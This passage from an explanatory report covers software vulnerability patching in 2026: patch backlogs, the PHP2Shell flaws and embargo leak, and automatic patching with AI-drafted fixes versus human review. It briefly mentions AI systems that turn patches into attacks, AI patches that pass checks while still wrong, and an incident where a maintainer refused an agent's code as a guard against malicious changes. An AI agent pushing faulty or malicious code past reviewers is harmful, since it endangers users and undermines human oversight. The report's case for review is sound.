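Automated triage would let the maintainer assess more reports, but a backlog may then form at the patching stage, because nine confirmed flaws a week also need nine fixes. Anthropic reports that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched bugs, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported.

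A project that owns its code and pays its developers can avoid this queue. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7 in a product that scans their own code. Anthropic attributes the faster patching partly to ownership, since these companies didn't have to wait for outside volunteers. The comparison is rough because their flaws may have been easier to fix, but it fits the experience of Mozilla and Chrome.

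### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, the makers of PHP had to fix two flaws under severe time pressure. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, each flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Most of the delay came long before the emergency:

- **2024:** An outside audit flagged one of the flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP took no action at the time.
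- **August 2026:** A review by AI companies brought serious attention to both flaws.
- **17 October:** Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- **20 October:** PHP announced an emergency release for 14:00 UTC the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the flaws leaked a day ahead of schedule.
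- **21 October:** PHP released fixes for four versions of the language. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

The fix was slow because PHP's security team could not agree on one. Some options would have broken existing programs or opened new ways to overload a server, and others needed changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. The team worked by consensus, few developers knew the code well enough, and nobody yet knew how to exploit the flaw to run code. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. Faster discovery would have helped little, because the audit had already flagged the flaw.

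The leak led to a dispute about who had caused it. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a software security company, of breaking the agreement to keep the flaws secret. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of exploitation justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong in any case. Amazon's record gives Chainguard some support because it suggests that somebody already knew about the flaws. But when one company ships a fix early to protect its customers, attackers can use the fix to find the flaws in everyone else's systems.

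Site operators then had to install the patch. InfoQ describes them spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (Helme, 2026) describes temporary protections that one web service set up in the hours before the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) adds that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and that mass activity against the flaws began soon after the release.

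The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. Later in October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks but no successful mass campaign. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of attacks doesn't show whether it had, because a quick response would also have kept the number low.

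### Automatic patching and human review

Automatic patching can mean that a system approves its own fixes or that approved fixes install automatically. The evidence for automatic installation is much stronger.

WordPress, a program that runs many websites, released an emergency patch on 17 July 2026, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Most administrators had not yet read the announcement. Systems such as exploit_agent, which turn patches into working attacks, could make such rapid attacks common. A person who installs patches by hand once a week, or even once a day, will often be too late.

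Chrome downloads updates automatically and applies them when the user restarts the browser. Google writes that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days, and that waiting for the restart can add significantly to the risk. Google is working on ways to replace parts of the browser while it runs, and is testing two security releases a week.

Chrome is also the best example of large-scale automated fixing. Models draft fixes for most of its vulnerabilities, a second agent criticises the drafts, and other agents write tests. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. SecurityWeek put the total for 2026 at over 1,800 by late July. But a developer still reviews each fix, so Chrome's record supports automation with human approval. Google doesn't report how many fixes later proved faulty.

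That approval is worth keeping. In the February 2026 tests on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, even for the best agent. If Chrome's drafts were equally unreliable, accepting all 1,072 without review would have put more than 200 bad fixes into the browser, though Chrome's checks may well be better than those in the test. PHP's developers faced a harder problem because they had to choose whose programs a fix might break, and testing could not settle that choice.

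A reviewer also protects a project from malicious changes. In AISI's incident, for example, a maintainer refused an agent's code. Automatic installation spreads a bad update as quickly as a good one, so Google is adding safety checks as it moves Chrome's third-party components to automatic updates.

Review can also leave users exposed for longer. PHP's team spent months trying to avoid the wrong fix while the flaw stayed open. If reviewers are scarce, their time is best spent approving changes, since each approval affects every user, and machines can do most of the installing. That division would work for browsers and ordinary websites, where a bad update is usually easy to reverse, but less well for critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that infrastructure operators often run customised equipment on which they struggle to test patches, and that some can't patch it at all.
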